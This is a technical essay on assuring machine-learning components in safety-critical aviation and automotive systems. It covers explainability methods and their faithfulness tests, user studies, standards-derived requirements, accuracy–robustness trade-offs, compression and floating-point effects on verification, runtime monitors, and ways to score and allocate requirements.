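A person can read some models directly, such as the steering formula in the Tiny TaxiNet studies. If the aircraft turns the wrong way, an engineer can quickly check whether the formula or the network's estimates caused it. A small decision tree is also readable. A person can read any single branch of a tree with 10,000 branches, but cannot keep the whole tree in mind.

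Researchers have also tried to make image networks easier to interpret. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a classifier designed to show what each patch of an image contributes to the label. It is disputed whether such designs reduce accuracy.

When a network is not readable, developers add an explanation afterwards using a second calculation, which can be wrong even when the network is right. A readable model avoids this problem because the model itself is the explanation.

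### How the main methods work

**Saliency maps** mark the parts of an image that most affected the output. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the network's score *S* for each pixel:

**importance of pixel *i* = ∂S / ∂xᵢ**

A large gradient at a pixel means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. But gradients can miss the real cause. Suppose the score rises with the brightness of the sign's white bar until it reaches 1 and then stays there. The gradient is zero on a very bright bar, although the bar produced the score. Integrated gradients avoids this by changing the image gradually from a baseline, usually black, to its real values and adding up the effects along the way. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels and marks coarser regions. Saliency maps suit any model that receives images, including a regressor or controller with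 a camera.

**Shapley-value attribution** divides the difference between an output and a baseline output among the inputs. It switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual ones in every possible order, and averages the change that each input causes. The best-known version is SHAP. Suppose the braking estimator gives these distances:

| | Dry surface | Slippery surface |
|---|---|---|
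| 15 knots | 5 m | 10 m |
| 30 knots | 20 m | 40 m |

The baseline is 15 knots on a dry surface, and the aircraft is travelling at 30 knots on a slippery one. Changing the speed first adds 15 metres, and changing the surface then adds 20. Changing the surface first adds 5 metres, and changing the speed then adds 30.

- **Speed:** (15 + 30) / 2 = 22.5 metres
- **Surface:** (5 + 20) / 2 = 12.5 metres

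The two add up to 35 metres, the full difference between 40 and 5. Ten inputs give 1,024 combinations to evaluate and twenty give more than a million, so most tools compute an approximation. The method suits regressors and controllers with a few measured inputs, such as the remaining-life networks and ACAS Xu.

A **counterfactual** is a small change in the input that would have changed the output. On the slippery surface, the aircraft needs 86 metres to stop from 30 knots but has only 85. From 29 knots it would need 82, so "one knot slower and you would stop in time" is a counterfactual. Counterfactuals suit classifiers, and controllers that choose between a few actions. For a regressor, developers must first set a threshold for what counts as a different output. For camera images, the smallest change is usually an adversarial one that nobody can see, so developers need a generator that produces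 realistic alternatives.

**Concept-based explanations** test whether a network uses a concept that people can name. To test for glare, for example, engineers collect images with and without it, record the network's internal activations for both sets, and find the direction that separates them. They then calculate how the network's score for a class changes when the activations move in that direction. The method is best suited to image classifiers, and it covers only the concepts for which someone thought to collect images.

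**Surrogate trees** are small decision trees that developers train to reproduce a network's outputs. They suit classifiers and controllers with few inputs. Even if a tree agrees with a collision-avoidance network on 97% of inputs, the other 3% could include the encounters in which the advice matters most.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model did. A common test is to delete the pixels that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's score falls. Suppose the sign detector's score is 0.95. Deleting the top 10% of pixels lowers it to 0.15, while deleting a random 10% lowers it only to 0.85. This suggests that the pixels ranked highest do matter to the detector's score.

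The deleted pixels must be replaced with something, and a sign with a grey patch in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the patch itself. The test can also reject a correct map. If there is a no-entry sign on each side of the taxiway, deleting one may leave the score unchanged even though the detector used both.

Testers also measure stability, which means that similar inputs get similar explanations. If the map highlights the sign in one image, it should not highlight the grass in a similar one. But a method that highlights the outlines in every image is perfectly stable, even though it gives no information about the network.

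Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps do not depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the learned parameters of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This should change any map that depends on what the network has learned. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random.

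With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values almost immediately stopped correlating with the original. An engineer looking at the picture could easily have missed the change.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks were no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without a model or training data.

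*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the test used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A method that fails on one task may therefore still be useful on another. Passing is only weak evidence that a method is useful, since a map that changed at random with the parameters would also pass. Developers should run the checks on their own model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to detectors, so the sign detector's developers can start from that procedure.

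### Limits on attribution

Some problems remain even when a tool calculates its attributions accurately. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. The attributions add up to the difference from the baseline, as they did in the 35-metre example, and in a model without interactions, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

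Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide how the model responds when one input changes slightly. In the worst case over all the models that a reasonably flexible network can represent,

**sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1**

Here sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, a sum of 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

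A detector with a single input shows why. Suppose its score depends only on the height of the sun, with a baseline of 40 degrees and an actual height of 6. The attribution must equal the score at 6 degrees minus the score at 40. If both scores are 0.9, the attribution is zero, even if the score drops to 0.1 at 5 degrees. The braking example has a milder form of the problem, since speed accounts for 22.5 metres but slowing to 15 knots on that surface would save 30.

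The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on eight datasets, ten networks per dataset. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as chance. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate input, whereas engineers usually look at whole regions, so the results do not show that a highlighted region is meaningless.

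Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of changing the input, running the model again and seeing how the output changes. This takes little compute for a frozen network on a workstation.

Correlated inputs also make it hard to explain a model by ranking its inputs by importance. Two temperature sensors on the same engine part give nearly the same reading, so equally accurate networks can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and include every input. The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. That figure comes from a preprint and needs independent confirmation, but the core of the proof is short and seems sound.

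The proposed remedy is to average the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and report ties. This is useful for learning about engines in general, but it would not help an investigator, because the aircraft carried one particular network, which may have relied on the sensor that broke.

### User studies

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help the operator. Researchers therefore have to measure what operators decide, separately for correct and incorrect outputs. Suppose a system gives 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are wrong. Without explanations, operators accept 90% of the right alerts and reject 60% of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly in 885 cases. With explanations, they accept 98% of the right alerts and reject 20% of the wrong ones. Correct decisions rise to 941, but the number of wrong alerts accepted doubles from 20 to 40.

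*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports the most encouraging result. The workers of one shift at a Siemens factory made 9,600 assessments of electronic products. All of them saw the same quality scores from an AI, but those who also saw heatmaps of the suspected defects did better. The comparison is fair because only the heatmaps differed, but the task suits heatmaps unusually well, since a worker can check the marked spot for a defect.

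Doctors have gained less from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The gain after adding the map, about seven of 875 readings, was not statistically significant, even though the surgeons were looking at each scan for the third time. In a randomised study of 118 people, also described in the review, counterfactual explanations led to better understanding and more trust than two other methods. But the participants were not experts, and more trust is an advantage only if the system is trustworthy.

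*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the benefit of explanations depends on the task. In one of its studies, seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy, but adding an explanation made them more confident without making them more accurate. On questions from a law-school admission test, people given a language model's explanations were best at following correct answers and at overriding wrong ones.

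Bad explanations can do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants had to predict an image classifier's answers. Those who received explanation maps unrelated to the classifier did worse than those who received no explanation. A map that behaves like an edge detector could plausibly have the same effect in a cockpit.

None of these experiments involved an operator who had to react within seconds. The developer of an explanation shown in a cockpit therefore has to test it with pilots in a simulator, and include enough wrong model outputs to measure how many the pilots catch.

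### Requirements derived from safety standards

In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) tried to determine what kind of evidence engineers and investigators need for a safety argument about automated driving. They searched AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, the general functional-safety standard for cars, for passages that call for explanatory evidence. From these passages they derived 19 criteria for seven stages of a system's life, from hazard identification to incident investigation.

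They then scored six methods by the type of output alone. A method gets 2 points if its output inherently contains what the criterion requires, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it cannot. One criterion, for example, requires a directed path from an input condition to a hazardous behaviour. SHAP gets 0 because its output is a ranked list, which has no direction. A structural causal model, which is a graph of causes and effects with an equation for each link, gets 2.

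| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasons written by the driving model itself | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary at a stage if the best one outscores the best non-causal method by at least 30% of the available points. At hazard identification, the structural causal model gets all 8 points and counterfactuals, the best non-causal method, get 3, a lead of 62.5%. The lead is 50% at both data management and incident investigation. Causal methods have no advantage at the other four stages. SHAP is admissible for defining safety requirements and for verification, and GradCAM only for verification.

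Priyadershi and colleagues note that their result depends on how one reads the standards. Where a standard requires an analysis of causes and effects, they take this to mean evidence of what would happen if someone intervened to change one variable. An engineer could also read it as requiring a well-reasoned account, in which case the criteria would favour causal methods less. They also did the scoring themselves, and propose that outside raters repeat it.

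A method can pass the rubric and still give wrong answers, because a causal graph scores full marks even if its arrows are wrong. For example, the paper's own trial applied seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog and changes in brightness, to 1,996 driving clips and fitted a causal model to the results. At the chosen significance level, the model linked only three of the seven to a change in the car's planned path. A simple comparison of the clean and disturbed clips showed an effect for all seven.

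They describe that comparison as a correlational screen, which seems too modest. The researchers applied the disturbances themselves, so comparing the same clips with and without them is already an intervention. For effects that engineers can produce on purpose, a controlled test may satisfy the standards better than a fitted causal model. Incident investigation is harder because nobody knows in advance which disturbance occurred. In the same trial, inferring the disturbance from the driving system's behaviour gave the correct answer 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% that always guessing the most common disturbance would have achieved.

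### Whether a critical system must be explainable

EASA calls explainability a key property that any safety-related AI system should have. The usual argument is that developers cannot test every situation, so someone has to judge how the model will behave in the untested ones. To do that, they must know why the model produces its outputs, and explanations provide this knowledge.

Testing leaves gaps, but how much they matter depends on the safety objective. For the sign detector, about 15,000 failure-free encounters can support the required limit without anyone having to understand the network. Where testing falls short, developers can use explanations, but they can also prove properties over a whole range of inputs or install a verified backup. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that explanations reveal why a model produced its output, given the maps that changed little after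 randomisation and the attributions that did no better than chance.

Opponents conclude that measured reliability matters more than explainability. A detector that misses 1 sign in 20,000 for reasons nobody understands is safer than one that misses 1 in 1,000 but whose decisions can be explained perfectly. EASA partly agrees, since it considers explainability impractical without prior confidence in the model's performance.

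The best argument for treating explainability as a quality criterion concerns shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the data but have nothing to do with the task. A well-known example is the classifier in the *Sparks of Explainability* experiment, which was supposed to tell huskies from wolves. The researchers deliberately trained it on biased photographs, so that it could rely on backgrounds such as snow. Such a classifier will get an excellent score if the test photographs have the same bias. Shortcuts also arise by accident. *Mask of Truth* describes how medical models that rely on irrelevant parts of an image appear better than they are and then perform poorly on data from elsewhere.

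The sign detector could have the same fault. Suppose every no-entry sign at the airports in the training and test data has a red lamp next to it, and the network has learned to detect the lamp. It could go through 15,000 encounters at these airports without missing a sign and then fail at the first airport without lamps. More testing at the same airports would not reveal the fault, but a saliency map that highlighted the lamp could do so after a few images.

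This is a good reason to use explanations to find faults, but they are not good evidence that there are none. A map that highlights the sign may be unfaithful, and some shortcuts, such as a slight tint from the camera used at one airport, have no location in the image. Once engineers suspect the lamp, they can check by painting it out of the images and, separately, painting out the sign. If the detector still reports a sign when only the lamp remains, it is relying on the lamp, and the engineers should add real signs without lamps to both the training and the test data.

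A regulator could therefore reasonably require developers to look for shortcuts and to use such interventions to show what the model depends on. It has much less reason to require the component to explain every output, unless operators have time to use the explanations and trials show that they help operators catch errors.

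## Trade-offs between the criteria

Improving a component on one criterion often makes it worse on another. Whether developers have to accept the loss depends on its cause. If the loss follows from a theorem, no future method can avoid it. If it is only a pattern in current models, better training or more data might remove it. Other losses result from a setting the developer chooses, such as a monitor's threshold.

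### Accuracy and robustness to attacks

Developers usually make a network robust to small worst-case perturbations through adversarial training, in which they attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. This tends to make the network less accurate on unperturbed images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable and proves that it is for an artificial task.

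In this task, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. The classifier also receives many weak features, say 10,000, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 when the label is +1 or −0.03 when it is −1. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

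An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the centre of all the weak features to the wrong side of zero. The strong feature hardly changes. Tsipras and colleagues prove that

**robust accuracy ≤ (0.95 / 0.05) × ordinary error rate**

For a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy, the argument is as follows:

1. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the classifier makes errors on at most 1%. It therefore gets at least four fifths of those 5% right, by following the weak features against the strong one.
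2. The attacker shifts the weak features on the other 95%. These inputs now look exactly like inputs whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier again follows the weak features on at least four fifths of them, and this time it is wrong.
3. The attacker makes the remaining 5% look like normal inputs with the opposite label. Overall, the classifier is right on at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy, whereas one that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both. More data would not remove this trade-off, because it is part of the task.

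Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that classes of real images are well separated, unlike those in the artificial task, whose random features overlap. In the CIFAR-10 photographs, the closest pair of training images with different labels differs by 0.212 in at least one pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack may change each pixel by at most 0.031. In all four datasets they examined, the smallest distance between classes was at least three times the usual perturbation, after they excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images. When classes are this well separated, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is always right, and remains right under any perturbation smaller than half the smallest distance between classes.

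*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) also objects that the altered inputs in the artificial task do not meet its definition of adversarial examples. In the version with 10,000 weak features, the attack typically makes the opposite label far more likely, so a classifier that changes its answer is arguably correct.

These replies show that an accurate and robust classifier can exist, but the nearest-member rule requires knowing every possible member of each class, and developers have only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that even when such a classifier exists, the data that suffice for ordinary accuracy may not be enough to learn it.

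Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from how networks learn. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images but only 44% on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, improved another robustly trained network on photographs of house numbers. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 92% to 94% and its robust accuracy from 54% to 62%, so it had not reached any fixed limit. On handwritten digits, one robust network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

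### The gap in current models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for two standard tests.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Change allowed per pixel | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Robust accuracy of the most robust model | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Its ordinary accuracy | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Ordinary accuracy of the best ordinary model | 99.5% | 91.0% |
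| Gap in ordinary accuracy | 5.9 points | 12.2 points |

Some of this gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared the ImageNet models with ordinary networks of the same design, the average gap was 8.5 points. A few robust models in the study did better than their ordinary counterparts, but by 0.4 points at most.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the figures may miss later progress. However, papers on new methods still report a loss of ordinary accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a modest drop and calls it a common trade-off in adversarial training.

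Ordinary and robust accuracy can still rise together from one robust model to another. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four robust ImageNet models. The smallest, with 45 million parameters, has 71.0% ordinary accuracy and 42.2% robust accuracy. One with 197 million parameters reaches 79.7% and 62.3%. An embedded computer may not have room for the larger network, so its developers could face a harder choice between the two accuracies than these figures suggest.

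For images, then, the conflict between accuracy and robustness appears with current methods but has not been proven unavoidable. Its practical importance depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a developer must choose between the two CIFAR-10 models in the table, and every attack on the ordinary one succeeds. The ordinary model misclassifies 0.5% of undisturbed images and all attacked ones, while the robust model misclassifies 6.4% of undisturbed images and 24.7% of attacked ones. The robust model makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 7% of images are attacked. In normal operation the share would be far smaller, but an attacker could raise it when errors are most dangerous, so a component exposed to attackers may need other protection as well, such as a second sensor.

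An average loss of accuracy can also hide a larger loss in some classes. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes studies in which adversarial training made accuracy very uneven between classes.

### Accuracy and readability

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that a model simple enough for a person to read is often no less accurate than a complex one, although many engineers assume otherwise. In her best-known example, a few rules based mainly on age and criminal record predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as a proprietary scoring system used in US courts. Her argument is strongest for data of this kind, where each input already has a meaning.

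Even interpretable models can lose accuracy when they are made more robust. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) describes a scoring model built from simple rules. Training it to use fewer rules made it more readable and more robust, but it lost some accuracy.

Readable models are harder to build for images because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. A decision tree might look for the white bar of a no-entry sign by testing whether certain pixels are white. If the sign moves ten pixels to the left, those pixels may show sky or grass, so the tree needs new branches. It would need thousands of branches to cover every position, size and kind of light, and would no longer be readable. Sound and vibration recordings pose the same problem. Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of an image with typical examples, but these still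 rely on an ordinary deep network to decide which parts are similar.

Developers of a model with a few measured inputs, such as a remaining-life regressor, should therefore also train a readable model and measure the difference in accuracy. If both meet the safety requirement, they can choose the readable one even if it is slightly less accurate. Developers of a camera-based model can at least keep the steps after the network readable, as in the Tiny TaxiNet studies, where a simple steering formula uses the network's estimates.

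Robust training might also make networks easier to explain. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradient maps of robust networks matched what people see in an image much better than those of ordinary networks. This is plausible, because training a network to ignore tiny changes should make it rely less on patterns that people cannot see. But a clear map is not necessarily useful, as we saw with the maps that resemble an edge detector's output.

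Robust networks also do not classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model predicted people's choices about half the time, whereas the majority answer of the other participants predicted them about 86% of the time. The models' result is weaker evidence than it seems, because each choice matches exactly one of the two disagreeing models, so the average over the four must be 50%. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

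### Reduced precision and pruning

To fit a network on an embedded computer, developers often store its parameters at lower precision. With 8 bits, for example, parameters between −1 and 1 can take only 256 values, about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes each one by up to 0.004. In a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, these errors mostly cancel out, and the total error is typically about 0.07, though it could in principle reach almost 4.

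Such an error matters only if the network's decision is close. In clear daylight, the score for "sign" might exceed the score for "no sign" by 5, so rounding will almost never reverse their order. At dusk the difference might be 0.05, and rounding could easily reverse it. Rare conditions are more likely to produce close decisions because the training data contained few examples of them.

In pruning, developers set the smallest parameters to zero and often retrain the rest. A small parameter can still matter for a few inputs. If a neuron outputs nearly 0 on most images but reaches 50 in glare, multiplying that output by a parameter of 0.02 adds almost nothing on most images but adds 1 in glare.

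Hooker and colleagues found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) that pruning image classifiers barely changed their overall accuracy but disproportionately reduced their accuracy on a small set of unusual or hard images. The pruned networks were also more sensitive to corrupted images.

A loss of this kind could be serious for the sign detector. Suppose the model detects a sign in 95% of all images and in 80% of those with a low sun, which make up 1% of the total. If pruning reduces the low-sun detection rate to 50% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls only to 94.7%, still well above the required 90%. But the component needs six detections in twelve images, so even if errors are independent, it now misses 39% of signs in low sun, up from 0.4%. If the sun is low in 1% of taxi operations, this alone causes 39 missed signs per 10,000 operations, compared with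 a limit of 2.

The size of the loss depends on the network and the compression method, so developers can't predict it from the number of bits or the share of parameters removed. They have to test the compressed model separately in each difficult condition.

### Proofs and the arithmetic of the deployed computer

Many verifiers ignore rounding, but rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, 1 + 0.00000001 rounds to exactly 1. Working from left to right, a computer therefore gets 0 for 1 + 0.00000001 − 1, but 0.00000001 for 1 − 1 + 0.00000001. For the same reason, two programs that run the same network can output slightly different scores.

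Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to disprove a verifier's claims. They trained small image networks and looked for failures in three steps:

1. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove that the network was robust at that image.
2. They found the permitted change that brought the network closest to an error.
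3. They made random changes of less than a millionth to this image until the software that ran the network gave a wrong label.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five ways of running each network, or 320 cases in all, and succeeded in 82. Of these, 32 came from a fast method of calculation that rounds less accurately. They deliberately chose images at the limit of what the verifier could prove, so the success rate does not mean that a quarter of all proofs are wrong. The results show that an attacker could find exceptions to a proof, and that a proof may hold for one computer and fail for another.

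Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger disturbance than the requirement demands offers no guarantee against numerical error, which can be much larger in some networks. A verifier could instead allow for the worst possible rounding at each step, but the proof then holds only for the way of running the network that it assumes. Developers could also restrict the network to values so coarse that rounding removes every numerical error. Reduced precision may lower accuracy, but it can make a proof more reliable if the developers verify the reduced network itself. Such a network can still be hard to verify, as with the traffic-sign networks in the verification competition.

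Developers who want proofs often have to accept a smaller or less accurate network. Jia and Rinard's networks had only four layers, yet the verifier was so slow that they limited the experiment to 32 images per dataset. Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but it reduces accuracy. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 networks trained this way for the competition were far less accurate than the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, although that model's robust accuracy is only an upper bound. This difference reflects current tools and training methods, and it matters much less for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu.

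### Safety and availability

A stricter runtime monitor accepts fewer wrong outputs but also rejects more correct ones. Tightening a given monitor's threshold can only add rejections, so this trade-off is unavoidable. A better monitor rejects fewer correct outputs while accepting the same number of wrong ones, but its developers still have to choose a threshold.

Suppose a component produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Suppose also that 1 in every 100 wrong outputs the monitor accepts leads to an unsafe event. When the monitor rejects an output, a fallback takes over, but the fallback may also fail. The last three columns give the expected number of unsafe events for three fallbacks.

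| Monitor | Wrong outputs accepted | Outputs rejected | Fallback fails 1 time in 1,000,000 | Fallback fails 1 time in 10,000 | Fallback fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |
| Loose | 40 | 160 | 0.40 | 0.42 | **0.56** |
| Medium | 10 | 890 | 0.10 | **0.19** | 0.99 |
| Strict | 2 | 3,098 | **0.02** | 0.33 | 3.12 |

With the best fallback, the strict monitor is the safest even though it rejects almost a third of outputs. This might apply to a taxiing aircraft that can stop. With the worst fallback, the strict monitor causes three times as many unsafe events as having no monitor, and the loose monitor is best. This could apply to an aircraft close to the ground in fog whose crew has no other guidance.

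Developers can check each tightening of the monitor separately. Moving from the loose monitor to the medium one catches 30 more errors, which prevents 0.3 unsafe events, but it rejects 730 more outputs. The change therefore improves safety only if the fallback fails less than once in about 2,400 uses.

In a critical system, availability is often part of safety. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues) says that a system should not stop when the lack of an output could be dangerous. Even when the fallback is very safe, frequent rejections make the component less useful, and operators may switch it off.

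### Minimum thresholds and weighted scores

Developers need a rule for choosing between designs. The simplest is to set a minimum for each criterion and reject any design that falls below one. Like the separate limits for missed pedestrians and ghost braking, these minimums prevent a strong result on one criterion from making up for a failure on another, but they do not help developers choose between two designs that both pass.

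A weighted score combines all the attributes into one number. Mattioli and colleagues propose such a method, developed in Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI. Developers arrange the attributes in a tree, choose a metric for each, convert every metric to a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully satisfactory), and combine the results, usually as a weighted sum.

Suppose an assessor scores two sign detectors in this way.

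| Attribute | Weight | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Robustness to rain and low sun | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Explainability | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Availability | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| **Weighted score** | | **0.77** | **0.75** |

Detector A ranks first even though it performs very badly in rain and low sun. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 on each attribute would have excluded it. The ranking is also fragile, because moving 0.05 of the weight from explainability to robustness puts B ahead of A, 0.76 to 0.74.

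Mattioli and colleagues recognise that a weighted sum treats the attributes as independent, and suggest the Choquet integral, which also gives weights to groups of attributes. It starts with the lowest score, which counts in full. Each further increase is multiplied by the weight of the group of attributes that reach it. In the example, the three attributes other than robustness have a combined weight of 0.7 in the weighted sum. If the assessor gives this group a weight of only 0.2, A's score falls to about 0.43, while B's can stay at 0.75. This corrects the ranking, but A's score still looks respectable, and only a minimum would exclude it. Mattioli and colleagues describe this part of the method as work in progress.

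Converting metrics to a common scale can also hide important differences. If the score is the share of signs that a component detects, one that misses 1 sign in 1,000 scores 0.999 and one that misses 1 in 20,000 scores 0.99995. The first misses twenty times as many signs, but the scores differ by less than 0.001, which would barely affect a weighted sum.

The mean of ordinary and robust accuracy can hide large differences in robustness. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks training methods partly by this mean. One method with 81.1% ordinary and 50.1% robust accuracy gets a mean of 65.6%, but so would a network with 95% and 36.2%, which would be much easier to attack. Bunzel reports the two figures separately for this reason.

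### Allocation from the hazard analysis

Safety engineers can instead start from the harmful events and work back to the component, as Pai does for missed signs. In *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) also put risk analysis first and then use metrics as constraints on the system. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022), another paper from the French programme, derives the model's requirements from those of the system and states them as quantities with tolerances. If new requirements emerge during development, the developers report them to the engineers who assess the whole system's safety.

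This approach lets developers measure many of the trade-offs in the same unit. Suppose the sign detector's model leads to 0.5 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. Converting it to 8 bits adds 0.4, and the monitor's rejections add 0.7. The total is at most 1.6, within the limit of 2. A stricter monitor that added another 0.6 would bring it to 2.2, so the developers would have to reduce misses elsewhere, perhaps by keeping some parameters at higher precision. They would still need a separate limit for false alerts.

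Allocation covers only the hazards that the engineers have identified, and the contributions may be too small to measure. It also gives no number for explainability, which does not directly cause or prevent a missed sign. Developers can instead ask who needs an explanation to prevent or correct a failure, and make that explanation a requirement. Allocation is still the best of these methods for setting limits, because a reviewer can check the reason for each one. A weighted score can then help developers choose between designs that meet all the limits, where differences in cost, memory or ease of maintenance may reasonably decide the choice.
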